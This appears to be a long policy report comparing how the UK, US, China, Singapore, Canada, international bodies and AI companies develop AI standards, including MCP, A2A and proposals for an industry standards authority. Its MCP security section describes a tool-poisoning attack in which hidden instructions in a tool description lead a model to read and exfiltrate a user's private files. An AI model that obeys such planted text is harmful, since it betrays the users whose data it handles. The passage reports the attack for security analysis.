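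NPL has a larger role than it had in the Hub's pilot. It runs the new Centre for AI Measurement, which is part of the innovation fund. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) describes the centre's call for evidence, which closed on 9 October 2026 and will help the centre decide which testing problems to tackle first. Crick points out that the same AI system may perform differently with other data or with less human oversight, so a buyer needs to know how far a test result applies to their own workplace.

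The centre could supply the methods that Aranda found missing from current standards. If it develops a reliable way to test hiring tools, for example, BSI could propose the method to an international committee, and the Hub could explain it to firms and find people to comment on the draft. But the consortium and the centre overlap with the Hub, so a small company may not know which of them to ask for help, and officials with a tight budget may wonder whether they need all three.

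### Influence or explanation

The UK has only one vote in SC 42 however much it spends, but it can send more experts, prepare them better and offer good drafts before other countries do. The case for the Hub's influence depends on the UK's ability to gain influence in these ways. If the Hub's training brings in a specialist who would not otherwise have found ART/1, the UK has a stronger team in every discussion she joins.

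The Hub can also bring foreign officials together, which is useful to the UK because it has less market power than the US, China or the EU. techUK believes the Hub puts the UK in a strong position to lead international collaboration. During the pilot, the Hub worked with or approached NIST, the OECD, the Standards Council of Canada and a German engineering association. Its partners also considered an international network of similar programmes, with the Hub as secretariat.

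Sceptics can reply that none of this gives the Hub control over what committees write. The EU decides which standards its AI Act needs, and large companies can still send far more people to meetings. Someone who learns from the Hub how to follow EN 18286 is still following a standard written for EU law. Even the Hub's users were less sure of its international influence than the partners were.

ETSI's AI security standard, EN 304 223, is probably the best example of UK influence over an AI standard, because it was developed from a British government code of practice. The AI Standards Hub's *Events* page lists a consultation session on the draft, so the Hub helped people to comment on it. But the UK's main advantage was that its officials had already written a usable text.

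On present evidence, the Hub is good at explaining standards that others write. Its influence on those standards is plausible but unproven. Explaining standards is useful because a firm that misunderstands one may pay for the wrong certificate. But this is a smaller achievement than leading the world in AI standards, and would justify a smaller budget.

BSI knows who joins ART/1 and who comments through its website, so it could help settle the question by asking each newcomer whether they came through the Hub. It could then publish how many of their comments it sent on to the international and European committees, and how many led to a change in the text. Counting the changes would need little extra research, because the committees already record a response to each comment.

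## How other countries organise AI standards work

Britain pays for a hub that mostly explains AI standards, while other governments fund different stages of the process. The United States pays experts to prepare drafts for private committees. China plans the standards it wants and sets up committees to write them. Singapore builds testing software, and Canada pays its standards council to identify which standards are missing.

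| Country | Who leads | Who pays | What it produces | Route to international committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Companies, through private standards bodies | Mostly companies; federal budget for NIST | Consensus standards; NIST guidelines and drafts | ANSI for ISO and IEC; State Department for ITU |
| China | Ministries and the national standards administration | State institutes and companies | Mandatory and voluntary national standards | Standards administration for ISO and IEC; industry ministry for ITU |
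| Singapore | A government agency and a foundation it set up | Government and member companies | Open-source testing tools | National standards body, plus published comparisons with foreign frameworks |
| Canada | Standards Council of Canada, which the government owns | Federal budget; companies that send experts | Lists of gaps and priorities; national standards | The same council for ISO and IEC |

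### The United States: private committees with public help

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation, represents the US in ISO and IEC and provides SC 42's secretariat. It accredits the bodies that write American standards but writes none itself. Since 1996, federal law has required government agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical instead of writing their own.

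NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a set of slides from a March webinar, describes government agencies as "one set of stakeholders among many" in this system. NIST is unusually active among these agencies. It does research before standards work starts, sends experts to committees and coordinates other federal agencies' work there. The slides list its contributions to 14 projects or series in SC 42, on subjects from synthetic data to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. NIST also provides the editor of a planned standard format for reporting AI incidents.

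NIST has sorted possible subjects for AI standards by how ready they are. It considers terminology, test methods and security both urgent and ready. It says energy use and conformity assessment need more scientific work first, and explainability needs "significant foundational work". SC 42 has still published a technical specification on explaining AI decisions, but it took almost five years. Given NIST's assessment, the delay may have come more from the subject than from the committee's procedure.

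Industry leads standards work in the US, but the government has strong views about the result. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in standards bodies to "counter authoritarian influence". NIST also invites people, in its slides, to form coalitions against "ill-founded work". An American company that sells in Asia might prefer a standard that Chinese customers will accept too, so its interests will not always match the government's.

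CAISI, the NIST centre that tests advanced models, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its part in standards is narrower than its name suggests, because it leads unclassified evaluations and writes guidelines while NIST's Information Technology Laboratory does most of the committee work. The centre's duties include working with NIST staff to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

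The new name follows a September 2026 executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that most people use that word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. ISO/IEC 22989 defines an "AI system", so a standards committee that wants to borrow from a new NIST document on "SI systems" must first establish that both terms mean the same thing.

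### How a zero draft becomes a proposal

NIST's most distinctive contribution is the zero draft, a nearly complete text that it prepares before any standards committee has started work. People had told the agency that AI standards were needed faster and from a wider range of contributors, two wishes that are hard to satisfy together. NIST began a pilot in March 2025, which works like this:

1. NIST suggests topics and asks the public which to choose. It offered four and took two: documentation of AI models and datasets, and testing. It set aside terms for the parts of an AI system and measures against the risks of synthetic content.
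2. It publishes a concept paper or outline. The detailed one on documentation came out in September 2025, and NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) asked for comments by 17 October.
3. It writes a full draft. The first, on documentation, appeared in July 2026.
4. It revises the draft in response to comments, as often as it thinks necessary. The deadline for the documentation draft was 16 September 2026, and the next version may be the last.
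5. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new project.
6. If the body accepts it, the committee can change anything in it.

Anyone can comment by email on NIST's zero drafts without joining a standards body or paying a fee, and the comments are made public. JTC 21 is much less open to outsiders, who cannot see its minutes or who argued for what. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, by Dunietz, who leads NIST's standards and guidelines group, also lists listening sessions, a federal working group and NIST's AI consortium as sources of advice. But NIST decides which comments to use, and it acknowledges that the finished drafts will be its own proposals.

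The documentation draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), has templates that would let readers compare one model or dataset with another. A small developer could start from these templates instead of designing its own forms (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation*, 2026).

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, objected that NIST's draft leaves out whole systems, even though many of the worst risks come from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. Suppose two employers use the same model to score job applications. One shows recruiters every application with its score, and the other hides applications that score below a cut-off. The model's documentation would be identical,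 but a mistaken score could do far more harm to the second employer's applicants. NIST could reasonably reply that a narrow standard is easier to finish. The group mainly wanted NIST to say that systems would be covered later.

The second zero draft, on testing, is still at the outline stage. It will give organisations a general way to plan tests around their own requirements, without prescribing particular methods. It therefore won't settle the disagreements over graders and prompts that the safety institutes found in their joint tests.

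The pilot has not yet shown that it saves time. NIST needed 16 months to get from the announcement to a first full draft. If SC 42 accepted the documentation project in early 2027, its normal deadline for a final vote would be early 2030. A good draft should shorten that, but committee members may want to reopen choices NIST thought it had settled. Foreign experts in particular may be wary of a text from an agency with a mandate to secure American dominance.

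### Standards for agents

In February 2026 CAISI started a separate programme for AI agents, described in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The concern was that companies would be slow to adopt agents that they could not trust or that could not work with other software. NIST would help industry write standards, encourage open protocols for connecting agents, and study agents' security and identity. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the National Science Foundation, which funds American research, helps pay for the development and security of open-source protocols.

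Identity is one issue a standard could settle. Suppose an AI agent asks a hotel to cancel a guest's booking. The hotel needs to know which person or company the agent acts for, whether they allowed it to cancel bookings, and whom to hold responsible if it cancels the wrong one. An ordinary password proves only that the person or software using it knows the password.

NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on identity by 2 April. By late October it was publishing design principles in a blog series that includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). On 9 November it released a draft set of terms for attacks on agents and defences against them, open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). It intends the terms to inform later standards.

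The programme had produced preparatory material after nine months. That is quick compared with SC 42, but companies were already connecting agents through their own protocols. NIST's work can still influence how those protocols handle security if it is published before developers have built so much on them that they are too hard to change.

NIST is also collecting comments until 22 February 2027 on CAISSI's draft practices for measuring "uplift", which usually means how much better a person performs a task, such as planning a cyberattack, with access to a model. The testing network's July guidance left out uplift studies, so the American draft could again become the starting point for an international text.

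### What Executive Order 14409 left to NIST

Despite this preparatory work, the White House gave the main decisions about dangerous cyber capabilities to other agencies. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to create two things within 60 days.

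The first was a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The second was a voluntary arrangement that let developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

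The order mentions NIST only once, where it requires the three agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary through NIST's director. The NSA's director sets the threshold, and the order does not list NIST among the bodies to consult on that decision. Tanner and colleagues describe NIST as "relegated to a consultative role" and note that nobody had made clear whether the new access arrangement would connect to CAISI's evaluations.

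The secrecy matters more for standards than NIST's lost rank does. A committee cannot turn a classified benchmark into a public test method, and a laboratory in Japan cannot check whether it gets the same result. There is a decent argument for secrecy, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers and let developers train their models to avoid the threshold. But a government could keep the questions secret and still publish rules for running the test and reporting the results. The order leaves room for this because it lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers, but it doesn't require them to publish a method.

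### China: the state sets the programme

China's government decides in advance which AI standards the country should have. In 2024 the industry ministry and three other state bodies set a target of creating more than 50 national and industry AI standards by 2026 and helping to develop more than 20 international ones. The target gives committees a clear list of work, but it also rewards them for publishing standards whether or not anyone finds them useful.

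Several committees write China's AI standards. An AI subcommittee of the national information technology committee follows SC 42 and has the same number. A second committee, TC 260, writes cybersecurity standards, including those for generative AI. The industry ministry added an AI standards committee at the end of 2024. Researchers at state institutes draft the standards with engineers from companies such as Huawei and Alibaba, so companies have considerable influence over the technical content, though they don't set the programme.

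China can also make a standard compulsory without a separate law that cites it. Since September 2025, a mandatory national standard has governed how online services label AI-generated content, with visible marks and information hidden in the file. Chinese services must follow this standard, whereas companies in the EU can choose another way to comply instead of using a harmonised standard.

China has taken part in SC 42 from the beginning, and the committee held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. China has one vote there, so its influence depends on the experts and proposals it can supply. The government-led ITU suits the Chinese approach better, and Chinese telecoms companies have long experience of its study groups.

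China made its latest proposal on testing in July 2026 at the AI for Good summit, an ITU event in Geneva. There, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems. Tanner and colleagues report that CAICT called on organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarking resources.

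The initiative, launched at an ITU summit, is an invitation to cooperate and not an ITU standard. An ITU group on benchmarking, Study Group 21, was the basis for a workshop at the same event, and CAICT could later take a shared method to that group. The offer may appeal to countries outside the network of AI safety institutes, but they would want to know who chooses the tests and whether they can see results unfavourable to a Chinese developer.

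### Singapore and Canada

Singapore began with software instead of a standard. In 2022 its media and technology regulator introduced AI Verify, a toolkit that companies use to check their own AI systems. It includes technical tests, such as whether a model treats groups of people differently, and a checklist on how the company manages the system. A year later the government made the code open source and set up a foundation to maintain it. Project Moonshot, a tool for testing language models, followed in 2024.

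AI Verify has no pass mark, which avoids the arguments about thresholds that have slowed JTC 21. A company can learn that its hiring tool rejects more older applicants and then decide what to do about it. The company also decides whether to tell anyone, which is the toolkit's obvious weakness. The toolkit is useful for standards work because running a test reveals hundreds of small practical problems, many of which a committee working only on paper would miss. Singapore has also published comparisons showing which AI Verify checks correspond to parts of NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, so a company need not repeat work for each.

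Canada concentrates on deciding what needs a standard. The Standards Council of Canada brings together companies, officials, researchers and civil society in its AI and Data Standardization Collaborative to look for gaps in existing standards. Organisations accredited by the council then write the national standards. The 2021 federal budget committed C$8.6 million to the council's work on AI standards over the five years to March 2026.

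The Canadian method is the closest to the UK hub's, but the council is also Canada's member of ISO, so it can take a priority from the collaborative straight into an international proposal, which the hub cannot do. However, Canada has no AI law for the standards to support. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended, as Faveri and colleagues recount. Companies therefore use the standards mainly because customers ask them to or because they expect a law later.

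### What ISO, IEC and ITU do together

All these national efforts feed into a crowded field. Faveri and colleagues cite a 2024 dataset of more than 1,400 international AI and related standards. ISO and IEC avoid some duplication by sharing a committee, SC 42, but the ITU works separately. The three have coordinated their general work through the World Standards Cooperation since 2001. In 2024, UN members asked standards bodies to cooperate on AI in particular.

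The three organisations responded by opening a shared database in July 2025 and holding the International AI Standards Summit in Seoul that December. Like the UK hub's database, it lets people search for AI standards from several bodies in one place. It does not help them decide which standard to follow when two on the same subject conflict.

In their Seoul Statement, ISO, IEC and ITU promised to consider the social effects of AI alongside the technical questions, pay more attention to human rights, involve more kinds of people, and help countries build expertise. These are sensible aims for committees that industry tends to dominate, but they are about as hard to check as those in a government's summit declaration. The statement did not assign subjects to particular bodies. Doing so would have been harder to agree on but probably more useful.

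Since then, each organisation's visible progress has come mostly from its usual work, which did not need the Seoul Statement. ISO and IEC introduced their merged rulebook in October 2026, SC 42 has continued its many projects on testing, and the ITU held its benchmarking workshop in July. SC 42 and Study Group 21 both work on benchmarking, so a joint method, or an agreement that one will use the other's, would be much better evidence of coordination.

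### Counting standards arrangements

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, used public information up to 31 August 2026 to assess how well 24 countries were prepared for the risks of the most capable AI. They led a large group of contributors for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation. Their framework has 22 indicators in six dimensions, and standards are among the arrangements that count towards readiness.

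Most of the 24 countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation, but worse on technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability. For some indicators, such as sharing reports of incidents and near misses, at most seven countries (fewer than 30%) had relatively stable arrangements. This fits the state of standards work quite well, since governments can set up a committee in a few months, while a reliable test takes years to develop.

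Qiao and colleagues warn readers not to treat the assessment as a ranking, and comparing standards work calls for further caution. Suppose two countries each have a national AI standards committee. One sends thirty experts to SC 42 and edits three projects, while the other abstains on most votes because its members lack time to read the drafts. An indicator based on whether a committee exists would score both countries the same. It also would not show whether companies use the resulting standards, or whether those standards are consistent with anyone else's.

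Public information can also make one country's model look stronger than another's. China's plans and committees are easy to find in government documents, while much of the American work happens inside companies, which seldom publish how many engineers they send to meetings. Contributors to the assessment include staff from CAICT, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and BSI, so several had first-hand knowledge of standards work and a stake in how their own country's work was presented.

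Better indicators would count experts sent, drafts that became projects, comments that changed a text, and finished standards in use. NIST's list of its SC 42 projects provides a little of this information. Few other national participants publish anything as clear.

### Compatible standards or rival blocs?

American and Chinese officials both talk about leading AI standards, which only one country can do at a time, but their experts sit in the same committee, SC 42, and vote on the same drafts. A country that left SC 42 would give its rival more influence over the drafts, and its own exporters would still have to deal with the resulting standards, because world trade rules favour international standards.

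Definitions of basic terms have stayed fairly similar. NIST's slides show four definitions of AI, from its own framework, ISO/IEC, the OECD and an American law, and all of them describe a system that produces outputs such as predictions or recommendations for some set of objectives. Lawyers could argue about the differences. For example, the ISO/IEC definition refers to objectives that humans define, whereas the OECD's also covers implicit ones. But a company could write one product description that satisfied all four.

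Management standards are also likely to remain compatible, since they leave many decisions to the organisation. A company can keep one set of audits and records and add whatever each country requires. The worst recorded mismatch among these standards, over ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, is between Europe and the international committee, not between the US and China. Friendly governments can end up with different standards when their laws have different aims.

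Rival blocs look most likely to form around tests of advanced models. The US government now measures some cyber capabilities in secret. CAISI's duties include looking for back doors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models. It has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Meanwhile, CAICT is gathering partners for its own evaluation work. A developer could pass in one system and fail in the other, and each government would have an easy reason to dismiss the other's result.

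Even so, the United States and China could share a testing method without trusting each other's verdicts. SC 42 could specify how to report the prompts, tools, number of attempts and graders in a test, and leave each government to set its own limits. An outsider could then tell whether two results differed because the testers had measured different things or because the governments disagreed about what was acceptable. American and Chinese experts would still have to agree on the wording, but SC 42 is one of the few places where they already do that regularly.

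A split in agent protocols could be more disruptive than a split in audit procedures. Companies that use different audit procedures can still trade, but agents that use different protocols cannot work together unless someone builds a translator. Developers have a strong commercial reason to avoid such a split, and this may have more influence than any government's standards strategy.

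## Standards that companies write outside the formal bodies

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 without going through a standards committee. Within five months, Anthropic's main rivals, OpenAI and Google, had promised to support it, and it soon became the usual way to connect AI applications to outside tools. MCP became a standard because enough companies used it, without a vote by any country. Some of the same companies now want to write safety standards for their own most advanced models, which is much more contentious.

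### How MCP works and who controls it

Before MCP, a developer who wanted an AI application to use a calendar or a database usually had to write a connector for that pair of programs. Connecting ten applications to a hundred tools could take 1,000 connectors. Because MCP is a common protocol, each program has to support it only once, so the same programs need 110 implementations.

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant when the office lease ends, and the lease is in the company's document store:

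1. The assistant connects to an MCP server, a small program that gives access to the document store. The two agree on which version of the protocol to use.
2. The server sends a list of its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the input it needs.
3. The model reads the descriptions and chooses the search tool.
4. The assistant asks the employee for permission, if its maker has built in that step, and sends the search request in MCP's format.
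5. The server returns the lease, and the model answers the question.

MCP covers the format of these messages, but not how accurate the answer must be or which documents the employee should see.

By December 2025, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers for the Model Context Protocol and 97 million monthly downloads of the main developer kits. There are fewer users than downloads because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly. OpenAI's adoption of the protocol is better evidence of success, since OpenAI competes with Anthropic and had launched its own plug-in system in 2023.

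That month Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation, which looks after open-source projects. Mexico Business News' *Major AI Labs Fall Short of Emerging Global Safety Standards* reports that OpenAI, another founder, gave AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents, and that the third founder, the payments company Block, gave Goose, a framework for building agents. The first members included Google, Microsoft, AWS, Bloomberg and Cloudflare.

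The foundation's board controls the budget and membership, while MCP's maintainers still make the technical decisions. Anyone can propose a change, but a maintainer has to sponsor it and someone has to show that it works in code. A small group of core maintainers then decides, and the lead maintainers, originally the protocol's two creators at Anthropic, can veto the decision. The handover reassured competitors that Anthropic could not close the protocol or start charging for it, but gave MCP's users no vote.

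### Security faults

The first version of MCP had no standard way for a remote server to check what a user had authorised. The maintainers added one in March 2025. In June they made it harder for a malicious server to reuse a person's login credentials elsewhere.

Other weaknesses are harder to fix. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack using a tool that appeared to add two numbers. The tool's description contained hidden instructions to read the user's private files and send their contents along with the numbers. The user saw only a request to add the numbers. A model processes tool descriptions as text and can follow a malicious instruction in them as if it were legitimate, so no change to the message format can fully prevent this. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse the use of a tool, but people who are asked for approval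 dozens of times a day will probably stop reading the requests.

There were also ordinary programming errors. One error in a tool for testing MCP servers could let a malicious website run commands on a developer's computer. Researchers reported it in April 2025, and the maintainers released a fix in June.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that security researchers catalogued attacks on agents too late for the drafting of the cybersecurity standard for the EU AI Act, and the working documents of January 2026 did not yet reflect their findings. MCP's maintainers could respond to a new attack within months, but only after thousands of people had started using the protocol. A committee could have considered the risks before publishing the protocol, but it would probably still have been writing the first version when the attacks appeared.

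### Agents and images

Google published the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 with more than 50 partners. MCP connects an agent to tools, while A2A lets agents from different companies give each other work. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists what it can do and how to reach it. A travel company's agent could use the card to find a hotel's agent, send it a booking task and follow its progress, without either company revealing how its agent works.

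Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation after about ten weeks, whereas Anthropic kept MCP for a year. Several large companies sit on A2A's steering committee, and IBM merged a competing protocol into it. This gave A2A broader leadership than MCP, but MCP had an easier start because a developer can benefit from it with a single tool, while A2A is useful only if somebody else's agent supports it too.

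C2PA, the standard for marking the origin of media, has been harder to spread. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition behind it in 2021. A camera or image generator that follows C2PA attaches a signed record of how it made the file, and editing software can add later changes to that record. Software can then detect whether somebody has altered the file without updating the record. A valid signature identifies who signed the record, but it does not prove that a picture's caption is accurate.

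C2PA depends on every company that handles a file. If a social network strips out the record, viewers cannot check it, and an image without a record may still be genuine. A faulty device can also sign a false record. In 2025, Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign an image it had not taken. The coalition has submitted its specification to ISO, so a standard can start with companies and go through a committee later.

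### Groups that write safety practices and benchmarks

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Membership is open to companies that develop frontier models. The Forum publishes reports on topics such as testing for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, and its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with one another.

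The Forum consults outside experts and has helped fund independent research, but no outside body has to approve its reports, and members face no penalty for ignoring them.

MLCommons has a wider membership, which includes chip makers, AI developers and universities. It is best known for MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computers train and run AI models. Companies submit their own results, and other participants can inspect them before publication. This review works well because chip makers have a strong incentive to expose a competitor's inflated score.

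In December 2024 MLCommons released AILuminate, a benchmark for how chatbots respond to dangerous requests in twelve categories, including violent crime and child sexual exploitation. MLCommons keeps half of the roughly 24,000 prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. Software grades the answers, and the chatbot gets one of five ratings from "poor" to "excellent". Most of these ratings compare the chatbot with reference models. For instance, a chatbot rated "good" gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as the reference.

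That rating helps buyers compare chatbots, but it does not establish how many unsafe answers are acceptable. Competitors are also less useful as inspectors when the question is how strict a limit should be, because they might all prefer a lenient one.

### What the companies asked for at Évian

On 17 June 2026, G7 leaders met about a dozen technology executives for a closed lunch at Évian, France. Only one previous G7 summit, at Deauville in 2011, had included company leaders in a formal session, according to *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026).

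Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse risks impartially and help countries cooperate. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* bases these accounts on anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC and on an OpenAI briefing.

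Two of CNBC's sources said Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, accepted the idea of American leadership. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that Donald Trump called the meeting "excellent" but stressed that the US was ahead of China. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said countries and AI companies were "coalescing" around the idea of a forum. He had an interest in describing the mood that way, so his account is weaker evidence of what other leaders thought.

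Nobody announced a decision on whether China could join. Lehane described a forum for "the different democratic countries", which would exclude China, but Altman's wording was broad enough to include it. The Next Web reports that Amodei wanted cooperation on a trade in chips and components that excluded China, while Quartz (2026) describes his proposal as coordinated limits on chip exports to China. Excluding China from the trade could also stop members from buying Chinese components.

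*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) had already compared three possible groups for writing frontier safety standards: the signatories of the Seoul declaration, a group built around the US and China, and one open to every country. Lehane's forum is closest to the Seoul group. Like-minded countries should find it easier to agree, but their standards would do little to control Chinese open-weight models once people have downloaded them.

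The lunch produced no binding commitments. Five days earlier, the US had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had disabled both models worldwide. This gave the other leaders a strong reason to take part in an American-led process. Lehane said standards could help ensure "continued access to the frontier models".

There was a gap for such a body to fill. *G7 France*, a book published for the summit, noted that countries had no agreed international standards for testing the safety of agents before deployment. But Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, had found it unclear what to standardise for advanced AI, when to do it and who should be in charge. The discussion at Évian was mostly about the last question.

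### From a public watchdog to a private authority

In July, Hassabis published a detailed plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the SEC. Under the plan, developers would voluntarily submit their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US. Industry would provide most of the funding. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should have a majority on the board (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

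The plan could apply to models from any country, so Chinese developers might have to pass tests they did not help write. It would exempt models below the frontier, which would spare most start-ups and universities.

Altman and Amodei published their own plans. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, all three agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the US government's role. Amodei wanted a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

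Meanwhile, Japan was leading a G7 safety project, the EU was putting its AI Act into effect, and the US and the UN were doing their own work. CEPA described the result as "a cacophony rather than solutions".

By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were planning to go ahead with standards without the government. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the three had been discussing a joint standards body, and OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. The White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected to new regulation. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李 (Li) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own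 standards body* (Gold, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against the companies' body.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively called their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes it as a body without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its organisers had not decided whether it would test models itself or leave this to the US government's testing centre. Li reports that some organisers doubted the centre had enough resources.

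The companies still describe FINRA as their model, but their plan leaves out the sources of FINRA's power. American law requires most brokerage firms to join, the SEC has to approve FINRA's rules, and FINRA can fine or expel members. The new authority's enforcement powers remain undefined, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). If a company could leave after failing a test, the authority would resemble the Frontier Model Forum more than FINRA.

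Smaller competitors worry instead that the new body will be too powerful. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere and had attended the Évian lunch, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies writing them. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments. If their models became capable enough, they might later have to follow standards that their competitors had written.

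### Wheeler's conditions

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, had already urged the G7 to accept the companies' offer on different terms. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he proposed that civil society and governments join the process, that governments oversee it and that the results be enforceable. He also wanted standards for companies' conduct in the market, including other developers' access to computing power. Google and Meta donate to Brookings, which says donations do not influence its authors' conclusions.

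Wheeler cites two precedents, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The G7 set up FATF in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. The Basel Committee writes rules on how much capital banks should hold to absorb losses. Central bank governors from the larger G10 group set it up in 1974, although Wheeler credits G7 leaders with creating it after the 2008 financial crisis. So when the committee wrote Basel III in response to the crisis, it already had decades of experience and national supervisors ready to apply its rules.

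| | FATF | Basel Committee | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards | Government officials | Central banks and bank supervisors | A body set up by AI companies |
| How it checks | Countries evaluate one another | Members review one another's rules | Tests and audits, details undecided |
| What happens after a failure | Public listing, which makes banks wary of the country | National supervisors can act against a bank | Not yet defined |
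| China | Member since 2007 | Member since 2009 | No announced role |

The precedents support Wheeler's point about enforcement. Neither the FATF nor the Basel Committee can make laws, but a country on the FATF's blacklist finds it much harder to move money abroad, and national supervisors can restrict a bank that holds too little capital. The US has comparable influence over countries that want access to its AI models. It would be harder to use such pressure against the US itself, and the US and the EU both missed the 2023 start date for the last part of Basel III.

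The precedents fit AI less well on measurement. A supervisor can calculate a bank's capital ratio from its accounts and compare it with a fixed minimum. AI testers do not yet have a comparable measure of the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon, and their results can change with the prompts and tools they use.

Basel's history also shows the danger of letting companies measure their own risks. From the mid-2000s, large banks could use their own models to calculate how risky their assets were, which helped to determine how much capital they needed. Banks' models produced widely different results for similar assets. In 2017 the committee agreed that a bank's own models could not reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure produced by the standard method.

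AI would be easier to regulate than banking in one respect, because only a few companies develop frontier models and a capable regulator could examine each one closely. On balance, the two precedents are good arguments for a body run by governments with companies as advisers, but weaker support for Wheeler's starting point, a process that the companies proposed.

### Adoption and committees compared

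| | Adoption, as with MCP | Committee, as in ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Four versions of the specification in about a year | About three years for a first edition |
| Access to the text | Free to everyone, including proposed changes | Outsiders usually pay for the finished standard |
| Who decides | A few maintainers | National bodies, by vote |
| Patents | Contributors license relevant patents free of charge | Patent holders may charge reasonable fees |
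| What an objector can do | Propose a change or start a rival version | Appeal or persuade countries to vote no |

MCP develops quickly, so developers have to keep up with frequent changes. A hospital that expects to use a system for ten years may prefer a standard that changes slowly.

Patent terms can decide whether a small company can afford to follow a standard. MCP began under a licence that did not mention patents, and the project has been moving to one under which contributors license any patents that their contributions need. But a company that never contributed could still demand payment for use of its patents. ISO, IEC and ITU ask patent holders to declare whether they will license a patent for free or on reasonable terms. If a holder refuses both, the committee has to write the standard without the patented method.

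The right to start a rival version offers little protection against bad maintainers once thousands of tools depend on the original. Committee decisions are easier to challenge, though companies often supply many of the experts who draft the text.

Brookings (2024) warned that government involvement could undermine the bottom-up, research-driven work that makes technical standards effective. That is a good reason for governments to leave protocols such as MCP mostly to engineers. If two companies' programs cannot exchange messages, both companies lose customers, so they have a reason to fix the problem. Outsiders should still examine the protocols' security, because an attack may harm people who had no part in choosing them.

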